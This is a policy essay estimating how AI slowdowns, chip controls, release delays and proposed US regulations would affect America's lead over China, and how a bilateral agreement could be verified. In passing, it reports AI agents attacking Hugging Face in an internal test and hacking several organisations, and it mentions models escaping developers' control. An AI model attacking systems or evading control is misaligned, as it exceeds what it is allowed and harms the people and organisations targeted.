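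This arithmetic assumes that the relationship between chips and months is the same at every scale, and that only chips and distillation separate the two countries. The figure for distillation depends heavily on DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model, and ChinaTalk itself describes such evidence as scarce. ChinaTalk also suggests that drafting as a whole is probably worth more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one part of it.

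IFP has also published somewhat different numbers. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) estimated that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China and a lead of about eight months, and that stopping distillation could add about seven more. A tenfold advantage is roughly 3.3 doublings, so with a total lead of 15 months, each doubling of computing power would correspond to about 4.5 months. The seven-month figure came from an estimate by American industry, which wants the government to act against distillation.

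As a rough check from other data, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability halves every 2 to 2.9 months. At that rate, a developer with half as many chips would be two to three months behind. But this is how fast developers catch up to what someone has already done, so some of the speed probably comes from following a leader.

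Halving American computing power might therefore cause a delay of two to four and a half months. That range may be too narrow because, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some common assumptions could change estimates of software progress by almost a factor of ten.

### Limits on computing power or automated research

One way to slow down is to limit what developers can use to build new models. The table applies the figure of 3.25 months per doubling to cuts of different sizes. Nobody knows whether drafting is worth a fixed number of months or a share of the lead, so the last two columns show both.

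| Computing power American developers keep | Advantage over China | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting recovers 6.5 months | Lead if drafting recovers half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | about 5 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | none | 3.25 months |
| An eighth | 2 times | 3.25 months | none | about 1.5 months |

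The lead would settle at these levels only gradually, since a cut doesn't make existing models worse. For deep cuts, the last column seems more realistic, because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer to the leader. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would remove a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. On any of these numbers, a cut of a half looks tolerable, while a cut of three-quarters would be risky.

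A slowdown would also leave American developers with spare chips, which they could use to serve customers or do safety research, keeping demand high. But if demand fell, Nvidia would have more reason to lobby for sales to China, and each doubling of China's computing power reduces the American lead as much as halving American computing power would.

A government could instead limit the use of AI to do AI research. The effect on the American lead is harder to estimate in months, because nobody has a good measure of how much such research speeds up AI progress. Fist and colleagues note that Anthropic's own tests suggested faster progress with its Mythos models, but that Epoch AI's index showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Suppose automated research lets American developers make 18 months' worth of progress in a year. If they gave it up, they would lose six months of progress each year,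 but Chinese developers would also lose whatever they would have copied from those six months. The lead would then shrink by less than six months a year, unless Chinese developers automated their own research.

### Releasing models later

Companies could instead keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. Suppose an American company finishes a model at the start of January and releases it immediately. On IFP's numbers, Chinese developers would match it 6.5 months later, in mid-July. Without drafting, they would need 13 months and match it the following February.

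If the company holds the model back until July, Chinese developers can't start copying it until then, so they match it the following January, 12.5 months after the company finished it. The public lead, measured from release, is still 6.5 months, but the company's real lead, measured from when it finished the model, nearly doubles. If the company waited a full year, however, Chinese developers would match the model on their own a month after its release. A delay of up to about six and a half months therefore doesn't shorten the public lead in the long run, but each further month of delay shortens it by a month.

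The first six months would look alarming, though. American companies would release nothing new while Chinese companies were still copying the models already on the market, so the gap between the two countries' public models would almost close. It would open again over the next six months as Chinese developers ran out of new models to copy, but a president who had promised to beat China might not wait that long. Companies could avoid most of this temporary narrowing by lengthening the delay gradually.

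In this simple version, drafting starts on release day, though some ideas leak out earlier. ChinaTalk uses a more general argument to reach a similar conclusion, that later release would probably sustain the true gap and might widen it.

But releasing models later doesn't slow the growth of their capabilities, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer had used the model. Later release protects the public from dangers that outside testers would have caught, but a company would still be building ever more capable systems in private. Fist and colleagues worry about the power this could give a company over everyone else.

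### If American companies stop the copying

ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that new safeguards have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90–99%. OpenAI says testers trying to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. If these defences hold, the American lead should grow towards 13 months. The United States could then make deeper cuts in computing power, but delaying releases would no longer hold China back, because Chinese developers would already have lost the six and a half months they gain from copying.

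Anthropic expects attackers to get around the safeguards. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. When Claude writes software, the code and most of its actions stay visible even if its reasoning is hidden, and a Chinese developer can check copied code by running it. Coding is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

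How much Chinese AI companies depend on copying is disputed. Moonshot has credited Kimi K3's improvement to changes in the model's design and denied that it came from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* objects that people talk as though the entire country distils, when Anthropic's February report accused only three of its many labs. Its author visited most of the leading Chinese labs.

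Being cut off from American models might even help some Chinese labs. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. *The Imitation Trap*, by AI Under Heaven, cites a report in the Chinese outlet LatePost that he thought copying Claude might keep narrowing the gap but would make it hard to overtake. The Information reported instead that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in 2024 that without more originality "China will forever be a follower".

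Chinese developers have made important innovations, mostly in getting more out of fewer chips. But American companies can read about those innovations, and because they have more chips, they can run more experiments. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, said in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* that efficiency and raw computing power "aren't substitutes at the frontier — you need both". A Chinese breakthrough that American companies could not quickly copy would make all these estimates unreliable. American models stayed ahead after the release of DeepSeek's R1, which at first looked like such a breakthrough.

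### Chips that reach China anyway

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule targeting a large gap in its chip controls, which had let Chinese companies rent abroad the chips they could not buy. Data centres outside the United States now need a licence to give a Chinese company access to more than the equivalent of about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's computing power for AI, and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. Such estimates vary a lot, and in the same month ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* put the rented share at two-fifths.

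If China lost a third of its usable computing power, a 16-fold American advantage would become a 24-fold one. That increase is a little over half a doubling and would add about two months to the American lead. Or the United States could cut its own computing power by a third and keep the ratio at 16 to 1. The "six months" in ChinaTalk's title is the delay in China's supply of computing power, and ChinaTalk expects a smaller effect on capability.

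The rule's effects may already be visible. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 model had missed its expected November release and could slip into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the company's major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its rented chips. DeepSeek and Zhipu are working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips, so the rule will hurt them less if those chips turn out to be good enough.

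Enforcement is uncertain, however. The rule doesn't clearly cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company might rent in Virginia instead of Malaysia. It also exempts chips used only for recommending content, which is much of what ByteDance does for TikTok. IFP estimates that smuggling provides nearly as much computing power as renting, which Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* puts at a fifth of China's supply. The government could also reverse itself. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips for data centres in Southeast Asia, which would have added about as much computing power as China now rents in total. Washington sent the applications back without a decision.

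### If AI starts improving itself

All of these estimates assume that AI makes roughly the same amount of progress each month, but recursive self-improvement could change that. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* argues that soon after AI can do AI research by itself, developers could run vastly more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and that better software could then speed up progress without new chip factories.

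Suppose AI progress in the United States became ten times as fast, and China reached the same speed six months later. In those six months, American developers would have made five years' worth of progress at the old speed. A lead that hardly matters today could then be decisive, and a country that had used up its lead by slowing down might regret it.

Automated researchers still need chips, so a country with 16 times as much computing power could run many more of them. China probably could not quickly turn a slight lead in software into a large one with the chips it has. Fist and colleagues also think that full automation might only keep progress at its present speed, because computing power runs short or new ideas get harder to find.

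Theft is another danger, and it has little to do with speed. AI companies cannot currently stop the best state-backed hackers from stealing a model's weights. If an American company built a model that could do AI research by itself, a theft could give China the same model within days, however large the American lead had been. A government that wanted the option of slowing down safely might therefore gain more from better security than from a few more months of lead.

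### How large a lead would be enough?

Amodei's point that the lead limits how far democracies can slow down is right for a complete stop. On IFP's numbers, Chinese developers would catch up in about six and a half months, or within 13 months without copying. They would then take the lead, but they would advance more slowly than they had while catching up, because they would have nobody ahead to follow.

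Amodei's limit is probably too strict for a partial slowdown. It assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's, but Anthropic's own complaints about distillation imply that it does.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that any lead would feel large enough. Several people in Washington told her that the United States should get further ahead so that it would be more comfortable pacing its AI development. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, no one had a clear answer.

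Her explanation is that people keep adding other advantages to the comparison, such as China's engineers, electricity, data and popular open-weight models. She thinks most of these have little effect on who has the best model during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to use more of it for AI. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so both countries train their models largely on the same Western internet.

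David Sacks is a good example of what she means. According to 80,000 Hours, he argued that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and concluded, "So really, every month counts." In July, when Kimi K3 made the lead look smaller, he drew the same conclusion. If both a comfortable lead and a near-tie are reasons to hurry, the size of the lead doesn't determine whether to hurry. A milder form of this criticism applies to Amodei, who wants the lead to be "as large as possible" and doesn't say what size would be enough.

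Qian's argument is less convincing if one cares about deployment. The popularity of Chinese open-weight models may be a poor guide to who will build the best model next year, but it matters a great deal to anyone who thinks, like Smith, that the country with the most customers wins. Politicians also have reason to want a margin when the estimates are this uncertain. They could answer Qian by naming in advance the lead at which they would support slowing down, such as nine months on an agreed index.

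### What China's government and companies want

China's AI plans emphasize using the technology. Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, told a House committee that the 2017 national plan and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative are geared towards bringing AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. AI Plus, which the State Council announced in 2025, aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. This looks more like Ding's theory of national power than an attempt to build superintelligence as fast as possible.

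But the 2017 plan also set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Chan notes that the military and security agencies have long sought AI for their own purposes. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He wanted it to be safe and controllable, and he wanted China to become self-reliant in advanced chips and software. Nothing in this suggests that he would hold Chinese companies back as a favour to the United States, though he might do so if he thought a model threatened the party's control or China's security.

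Beijing may soon have to decide how widely to release China's most capable AI models. Fist and colleagues estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, and Tang Jie of Zhipu (Z.ai) made a similar prediction in June. In *China's Mythos Moment*, ChinaTalk asks whether Xi would license such a model, lock it down or let it be released freely. In *Kimi and Xi*, it questions whether the support for open-source AI that Xi expressed in Shanghai in July will last. If Beijing kept its best models from the public, it would slow their spread without any agreement with Washington.

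The smaller Chinese companies would find it hard to slow down on their own. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai don't make a profit, and they have to keep releasing new models to raise money. A slowdown in America would give them a rare chance to look like leaders, even if they lacked the chips to stay ahead for long.

Chinese critics also have reasons to distrust American talk of safety. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) criticizes American companies for calling a widely accepted technique intellectual property theft, and even a threat to national security, when Chinese companies use it. Beijing could easily be just as suspicious of pacing, and see Amodei's combination of pacing and tighter chip controls as a plan to hold China in second place and then ask it to agree. Americans would probably turn down the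 same offer from a country ahead of them. This suspicion makes an agreement harder to reach, though it doesn't show that the safety concerns are false.

### Is the race an American story?

Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that the idea of a race obscures differences between the two countries' strategies. Private investment drives American AI, and American companies lead in large models and software agents. State planning plays a bigger part in China, which leads in robots and other physical uses of AI and is trying to rely less on foreign chips.

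The idea of a race is also useful to particular companies. As 80,000 Hours points out, Jensen Huang has warned that China is "nanoseconds behind" while asking for permission to sell it more Nvidia chips. Selling China the equipment it most needs would make little sense if the race were as close and as important as he says, though he replies that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Anthropic and OpenAI benefit too, because the idea of a race helps them get government action against cheaper competitors that copy their models.

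The story that China is racing to overtake the United States in AI is partly true, though it may suit the people who tell it. Chinese executives talk about overtaking American companies, and when Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Fable in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long". Chinese companies release models that compete directly with American ones and have worked hard to get the chips to train them. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented Nvidia chips there.

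So there is a real race between companies, but there is weaker evidence that the Chinese government sees itself as racing to be first to superintelligence. Chinese companies that are mainly chasing American products would have less to chase if American companies slowed down. DeepSeek seems to be an example. A person familiar with the company told AI Under Heaven that without the launch of ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars.

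### What an agreement would need

In September 2026, with Xi expected in Washington that month, Chinese officials were warning that AI posed threats to security and governance. On 8 September, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation.

The easiest agreements to reach are ones that neither side has to check. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries could similarly agree to tell each other about serious AI incidents. If a swarm of American AI agents accidentally attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick warning could stop Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate. Each side would have its own reasons to give such warnings, although either could keep quiet about an embarrassing failure.

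If countries agreed to slow down, each could gain by cheating, so compliance would have to be checked. According to Fist and colleagues, inspectors would first have to know where the large data centres are. Intelligence agencies would also need to look for undeclared ones with satellites, heat sensors and records of chip sales, much as they already track nuclear material.

Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing without seeing a company's secrets. Power use and temperature can reveal whether a data centre is training a model or only serving customers. Early evidence suggests the two are fairly easy to tell apart when nobody is trying to hide anything, but a country that was cheating would try to hide what it was doing. Cryptographic methods can prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing anything else, but they are far too slow for the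 largest models.

Most of these tools don't yet exist as working prototypes. Fist and colleagues propose building a data centre designed for inspection and holding a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching other teams cheating. They also want the two governments to prepare verification through their existing dialogue on AI. One precedent is Project Vela, which the American government set up to detect Soviet violations of the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests.

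Some promises would be much harder to check than others. A ban on training new models in a declared data centre might be practical to verify, because training models and serving customers use chips differently. A rule that companies may continue reinforcement learning only to make models safer may be impossible to verify even in principle, because it depends on the purpose of the training. Limits on automated AI research would probably fall between the two. An AI agent designing its own successor spends much of its time writing code and running small experiments, which could look a lot like ordinary customer work from outside the data centre.

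## Does regulation cost a country its lead or its customers?

Rules that make AI companies publish safety plans or test their models would probably shorten the American lead over China by days. Limits on how fast AI may improve could shorten it by months, because their purpose is to slow developers down. It is harder to tell whether rules lose a country its customers. Europeans have had to wait for several American AI products, mostly because of privacy and competition law rather than AI rules, yet people in some European countries use AI more than Americans do.

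### What opponents of regulation say

Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the May 2025 hearing at which Brad Smith testified. He said in the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". At the hearing, he asked the four witnesses, all from the AI industry, what rules like the EU's would do to America. According to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, he said afterwards that all four had called such rules disastrous. In the committee's *We Must Do Both*, he said that losing the race would be devastating for global values because the winner's values would prevail.

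By September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were asking for a slowdown, and Republicans were arguing mainly against a pause. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told CNN, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). But he told NBC the same day that Congress had to "put up some guardrails" without losing the country's edge over China (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026).

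Five days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken more strongly, saying "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes his reason for not stopping: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." Yet by the end of the month he had spent 12 hours with China's vice-premier and discussed a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Reporter.gr's *Μπέσεντ*.

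Cruz was criticizing European-style rules, and Johnson and Bessent a complete halt. Such a halt could erase the American lead within about a year if China kept developing AI, but that is no reason to oppose a law that makes a company publish its safety plan.

### From three days to several months

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander tried to estimate the cost of the cheaper rules. The two best-known state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, focus on disclosure and testing. Large developers have to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, check whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government about any that could.

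Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumed a large company would spend more on testing, perhaps $25 million. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add no more than 0.1% to that cost. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% instead. He allowed another 1% for demands that might come next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

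If the United States could train a model ten times as large as China's best, a 2% increase in cost would reduce that to about 9.8 times. The Institute for Progress's figures, which value each halving of American computing power at 3.25 months of lead, turn this into time. A 2% increase is equivalent to about 0.029 of a halving, so the lead would shrink by

0.029 × 3.25 ≈ 0.09 months,

or about three days. Alexander compares this with selling China advanced chips, which could cut the American advantage from ten times or more to about two. By the same arithmetic, that would cost at least seven and a half months. He finds it odd that David Sacks opposed safety rules in the name of the race while working to loosen chip controls.

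Approval before release costs more than testing, because a company earns nothing from a finished model while waiting to release it. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion in September. If a new model would raise that by 10% (an invented figure), a month's wait would cost the company about $540 million, more than 20 times Alexander's testing budget. But the wait would have little effect on the US lead, because Chinese developers could not start copying the model until its release.

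China already requires a security assessment before launch, and its open-weight models still lead the world in downloads. This shows that a country can make companies wait for permission without destroying its AI industry. But the assessment mainly concerns political content, so it is a poor guide to how much requiring safety approval would hold an industry back.

Limits on the growth of capability are a different matter. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Suppose a company finishes a model every six months, and each model makes the company's research 20% faster. Without a wait, the company would do 6 × 1.2 = 7.2 months' worth of work at the old speed in the next six months. With a 90-day wait, it would work at the old speed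 for three months and the new speed for three, doing 3 + 3.6 = 6.6 months' worth. It could make up the 0.6-month difference in half a month at the new speed.

If each model doubled the speed of research instead, the same rule would set research back by a month and a half out of every six. The setback from waiting is therefore small at first and grows as AI contributes more to AI research. It is large by the time AI contributes a lot, which is when Amodei most wants developers to slow down.

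| Kind of rule | Money | Delay | Effect on the American lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Well under 1% of training costs | Almost none | Too small to measure |
| Testing before release | 0.1% to 2% of training costs | Days or weeks | About three days |
| Approval before release | Perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars in late sales | About a month, or longer if officials are slow | Small, because copying also starts later |
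| A 90-day wait before a model helps build its successor | Mostly lost research time | Two to six weeks in every six months | Grows as AI does more of the research |
| Safety thresholds that a developer must meet before going further | Impossible to estimate | No upper limit | Could use up the whole lead |

### Costs that no budget shows

Rohit Krishnan replies to Alexander in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He agrees with most steps of Alexander's argument but not its conclusion, because a company cannot keep safety work separate from everything else it does. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 staff, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, and he thinks the department holds the company back by far more than 2.5%. He also expects rules to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

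Alexander replied in a comment on Strange Loop Canon that his 1% estimate already included complexity, staff and delay. It did, but he based it on asking a few people at AI companies. Krishnan has no better evidence, since he doesn't measure how much Facebook's lawyers slow the company down.

Alexander may also have overestimated the cost of training GPT-6. If it was a tenth of his lowest estimate and compliance costs stayed the same, regulation would add 20% to the cost of training rather than 2%. Even then, the lead would shrink by a little under a month.

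Krishnan's point about speed is more serious, because Alexander treats a rule as a one-time cut in model size, whereas lost speed adds up over time. A company whose research ran 2% slower would lose about a week every year, and at 20% slower it would lose nearly two and a half months. Chinese developers would lose some of that time too, because they would have less to copy, but the American lead could still gradually shrink.

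Alexander was estimating the cost only of the laws under discussion in 2025, and he accepts that stronger ones might one day slow American AI substantially. Some of the proposals from late 2026 could do that. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory third-party testing in June 2026, and by November he was asking for a speed limit. Krishnan could fairly cite this as an example of rules growing, though AI agents had hacked several organisations between June and November.

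Both writers worry more about rules for the people who use AI. Alexander's example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which would require schools, hospitals and businesses to assess every year whether their AI discriminates. A company that spends billions on training can absorb the cost of a safety test, but a small clinic might decide that AI is not worth the paperwork. If Jeffrey Ding is right that national power comes from using a technology widely, rules like Colorado's could weaken the country more than SB 53 does.

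### Mutually assured deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, rejects the idea that safety rules make a country lose the AI race. He calls this idea the "Regulation Sacrifice". He says its supporters promise that dropping rules will produce a lasting lead, faster innovation and a safer country, and he thinks all three promises are false.

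Abiri doubts that a lead would last, citing a comparison in which the gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He sees no sense in giving up safety permanently for an advantage that disappears within months. But Chinese models have still trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, because American companies kept improving theirs too. A small gap in test scores can also represent months of work. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, a lead of a few months could matter much more than it does now.

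He argues that clear rules help innovation by reducing uncertainty and attracting investment. He credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. One of his sources, a review by the economists Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology.

This is better evidence that rules do little harm than that they speed anything up. Limits on exhaust fumes gave drivers a reason to buy electric cars. But a requirement to test whether a chatbot could help make a bioweapon creates no similar market, although it may reassure some business customers. Abiri doesn't need to show that rules speed anything up, because the case for abolishing them is weak if they do little harm.

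Most of the article concerns security. Abiri expects deregulation to help hackers and propagandists in the near term. Later it would give small groups the help they need to make biological weapons, and eventually it would lead countries to deploy systems that nobody can control.

Abiri's argument is weakest as advice to one country acting alone. American rules would not stop a terrorist from downloading a Chinese model and removing its safeguards. If AI abilities spread within months, as he says, then one country's precautions lose their value about as fast as its lead does. Abiri could reply that Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, so an ability that American companies hold back should reach everyone later. He could also reply that an American system that escapes its developers' control would harm Americans whatever China did.

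Abiri sees the same pattern in China. Chinese regulators included a blanket licensing requirement in their 2023 draft rules for generative AI, then dropped it, along with a strict clause on accuracy. They kept the security assessments and the duty to uphold "core socialist values". Abiri admits this evidence is more circumstantial than the American evidence, because Chinese officials deliberate in private. If he is right, each government's haste gives the other a reason to cut its rules.

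### Do people use AI more when they trust it?

Rules might also win customers, if people avoid AI they distrust. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) call reasonable safeguards a precondition for progress. They cite the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. They also cite a United Nations Development Programme poll that found the most trust in low-income countries and the least in the richest.

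These are only correlations, and they don't show a consistent link between regulation and trust. People trust AI in China, which controls it strictly, but also in poor countries that have hardly any AI rules. Klaassen and McDonald suggest that people in China trust AI because digital technology has visibly improved payments, transport and health care there over the past twenty years. If so, an American safety law might do little to raise trust in AI.

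Many people also use AI without trusting it. In a 2025 study, the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it, and 70% thought it needed regulation. Distrust may affect what people let AI do more than whether they use it, so someone might ask a chatbot for a recipe but not let it manage their pension.

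Europe's good reputation for regulating has not brought it many customers either. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% of people trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Yet American sites received 93% of visits to the main chatbots in August 2025.

None of these surveys measured whether buyers would choose one country's AI over another's because of its safety rules. Governments and hospitals may care more about safety rules than ordinary users do, since they sign long contracts and are held responsible for failures. They also have reason to prefer predictable rules. A fixed 30-day review would probably worry a foreign hospital less than the export controls of June 2026, which cut off its supplier almost overnight.

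### What happened in Europe

Europeans did have to wait for American AI products. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans in March 2023 and to the EU in July. Anthropic offered Claude in the United States in July 2023 and in the EU in May 2024. Apple's AI features reached iPhones in the EU about five months after they reached American ones, and Meta's assistant reached the EU about 18 months after its American launch.

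The EU's AI Act can explain little of these delays, because its duties for developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2025. Google and Meta had to satisfy Ireland's privacy regulator, and Apple blamed a competition law, the Digital Markets Act. These cases show that regulation can delay a product by months, but not that safety testing would.

The delays also did little to help China. Rules in a customer's country apply to every supplier. Italy's privacy regulator, for example, blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023 and DeepSeek in January 2025. A European law can therefore leave Europeans with fewer products without favouring Chinese ones. Rules in the supplier's own country are more likely to affect who wins a deployment race, but Europe's experience offers little evidence about those rules.

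Waiting did not leave Europeans far behind as users, either. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 more than 40% of working-age people in Norway, Ireland, France and Spain used generative AI, compared with about 28% in the United States. This is only a correlation. These countries might have used even more AI under looser rules, and the good public services and fast internet in many of them may explain some of their high use. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that European regulation keeps people from using AI.

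The AI Act's heaviest duties have not taken effect. They cover high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, and the first of them were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported in July 2026, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. When Cruz warned Americans about the rules in 2025, most were not yet in effect, and the cost of the high-risk duties can't be measured for at least another year. Companies that had prepared for the original date paid for some of that work early, an expense caused by the change to the rules as well as by the rules themselves.

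### Who would enforce the new proposals?

Amodei's plan for American legislation has five principles:

- Companies would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine it, and the government could block an unsafe one.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build a better one.
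- They would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they comply. He still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He thinks the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions, and according to Mowshowitz, he supports three chip bills to protect that lead.

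Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI without addressing how to control the officials who could shut it down. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that rules for companies that can afford large legal teams would also protect those companies from newcomers. Le Pogam has a point about officials, given how suddenly the Commerce Department acted in June. Mowshowitz has the opposite worry, that a company could write a risk report to satisfy the law while ignoring its purpose. He says Anthropic already has one safety document for California's law and another for its real policy.

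Within hours, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold of capability, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity means better predictions.

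Perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models each give the next word a probability of 1 in 16. The first treats the word as one token, giving it a perplexity of 16. The second splits the word into two tokens, gives each a probability of 1 in 4, and has a perplexity of 4, although it predicts the word no better. Companies could fix this by measuring per character. But perplexity also misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code.

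The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump presented on 29 September and called "morally binding", is much lighter. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, while the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and gives the government no auditor of its own.

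Congress had stronger bills before it by December. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the news site Transformer, describes three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give the regulator that power without setting binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest and ban superintelligent AI. Cruz's SANDBOX Act would instead help companies try new uses of AI that outdated federal rules hinder, according to a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee.

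| Proposal | Who would enforce it | What has to be true of China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei's five principles | A government agency, with outside evaluators and the courts | Chip controls keep it far enough behind |
| OpenAI's evolving limits | Nobody named | Its developers accept the same limits, or gain little by refusing |
| White House Accord | Each company's own board | Very little, since companies need not slow down |
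| FRONTIER Act | New Commerce Department regulator, which could block a dangerous model | Very little, unless the regulator blocks many models |
| MONITOR Act | The same, by approving each advanced model | It cannot overtake during a review |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The same, with evaluators inside companies | It stays behind even if American progress slows |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | It stops too, or its going first is the smaller danger |

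The Commerce Department would be an awkward regulator, because it also promotes American AI abroad. An official who blocked a model for safety reasons could be holding back a product that colleagues were trying to sell to Kenya.

Johnson and Sacks would rather let the companies slow down on their own. But Amodei has said that some kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support, The Indian Express reported. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so companies may need Congress to act before they can slow down together.

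A new law would also take time. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out that Trump could veto a bill. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, in mid-2028 at the earliest. In September 2026, Amodei warned of a danger six to twelve months away.

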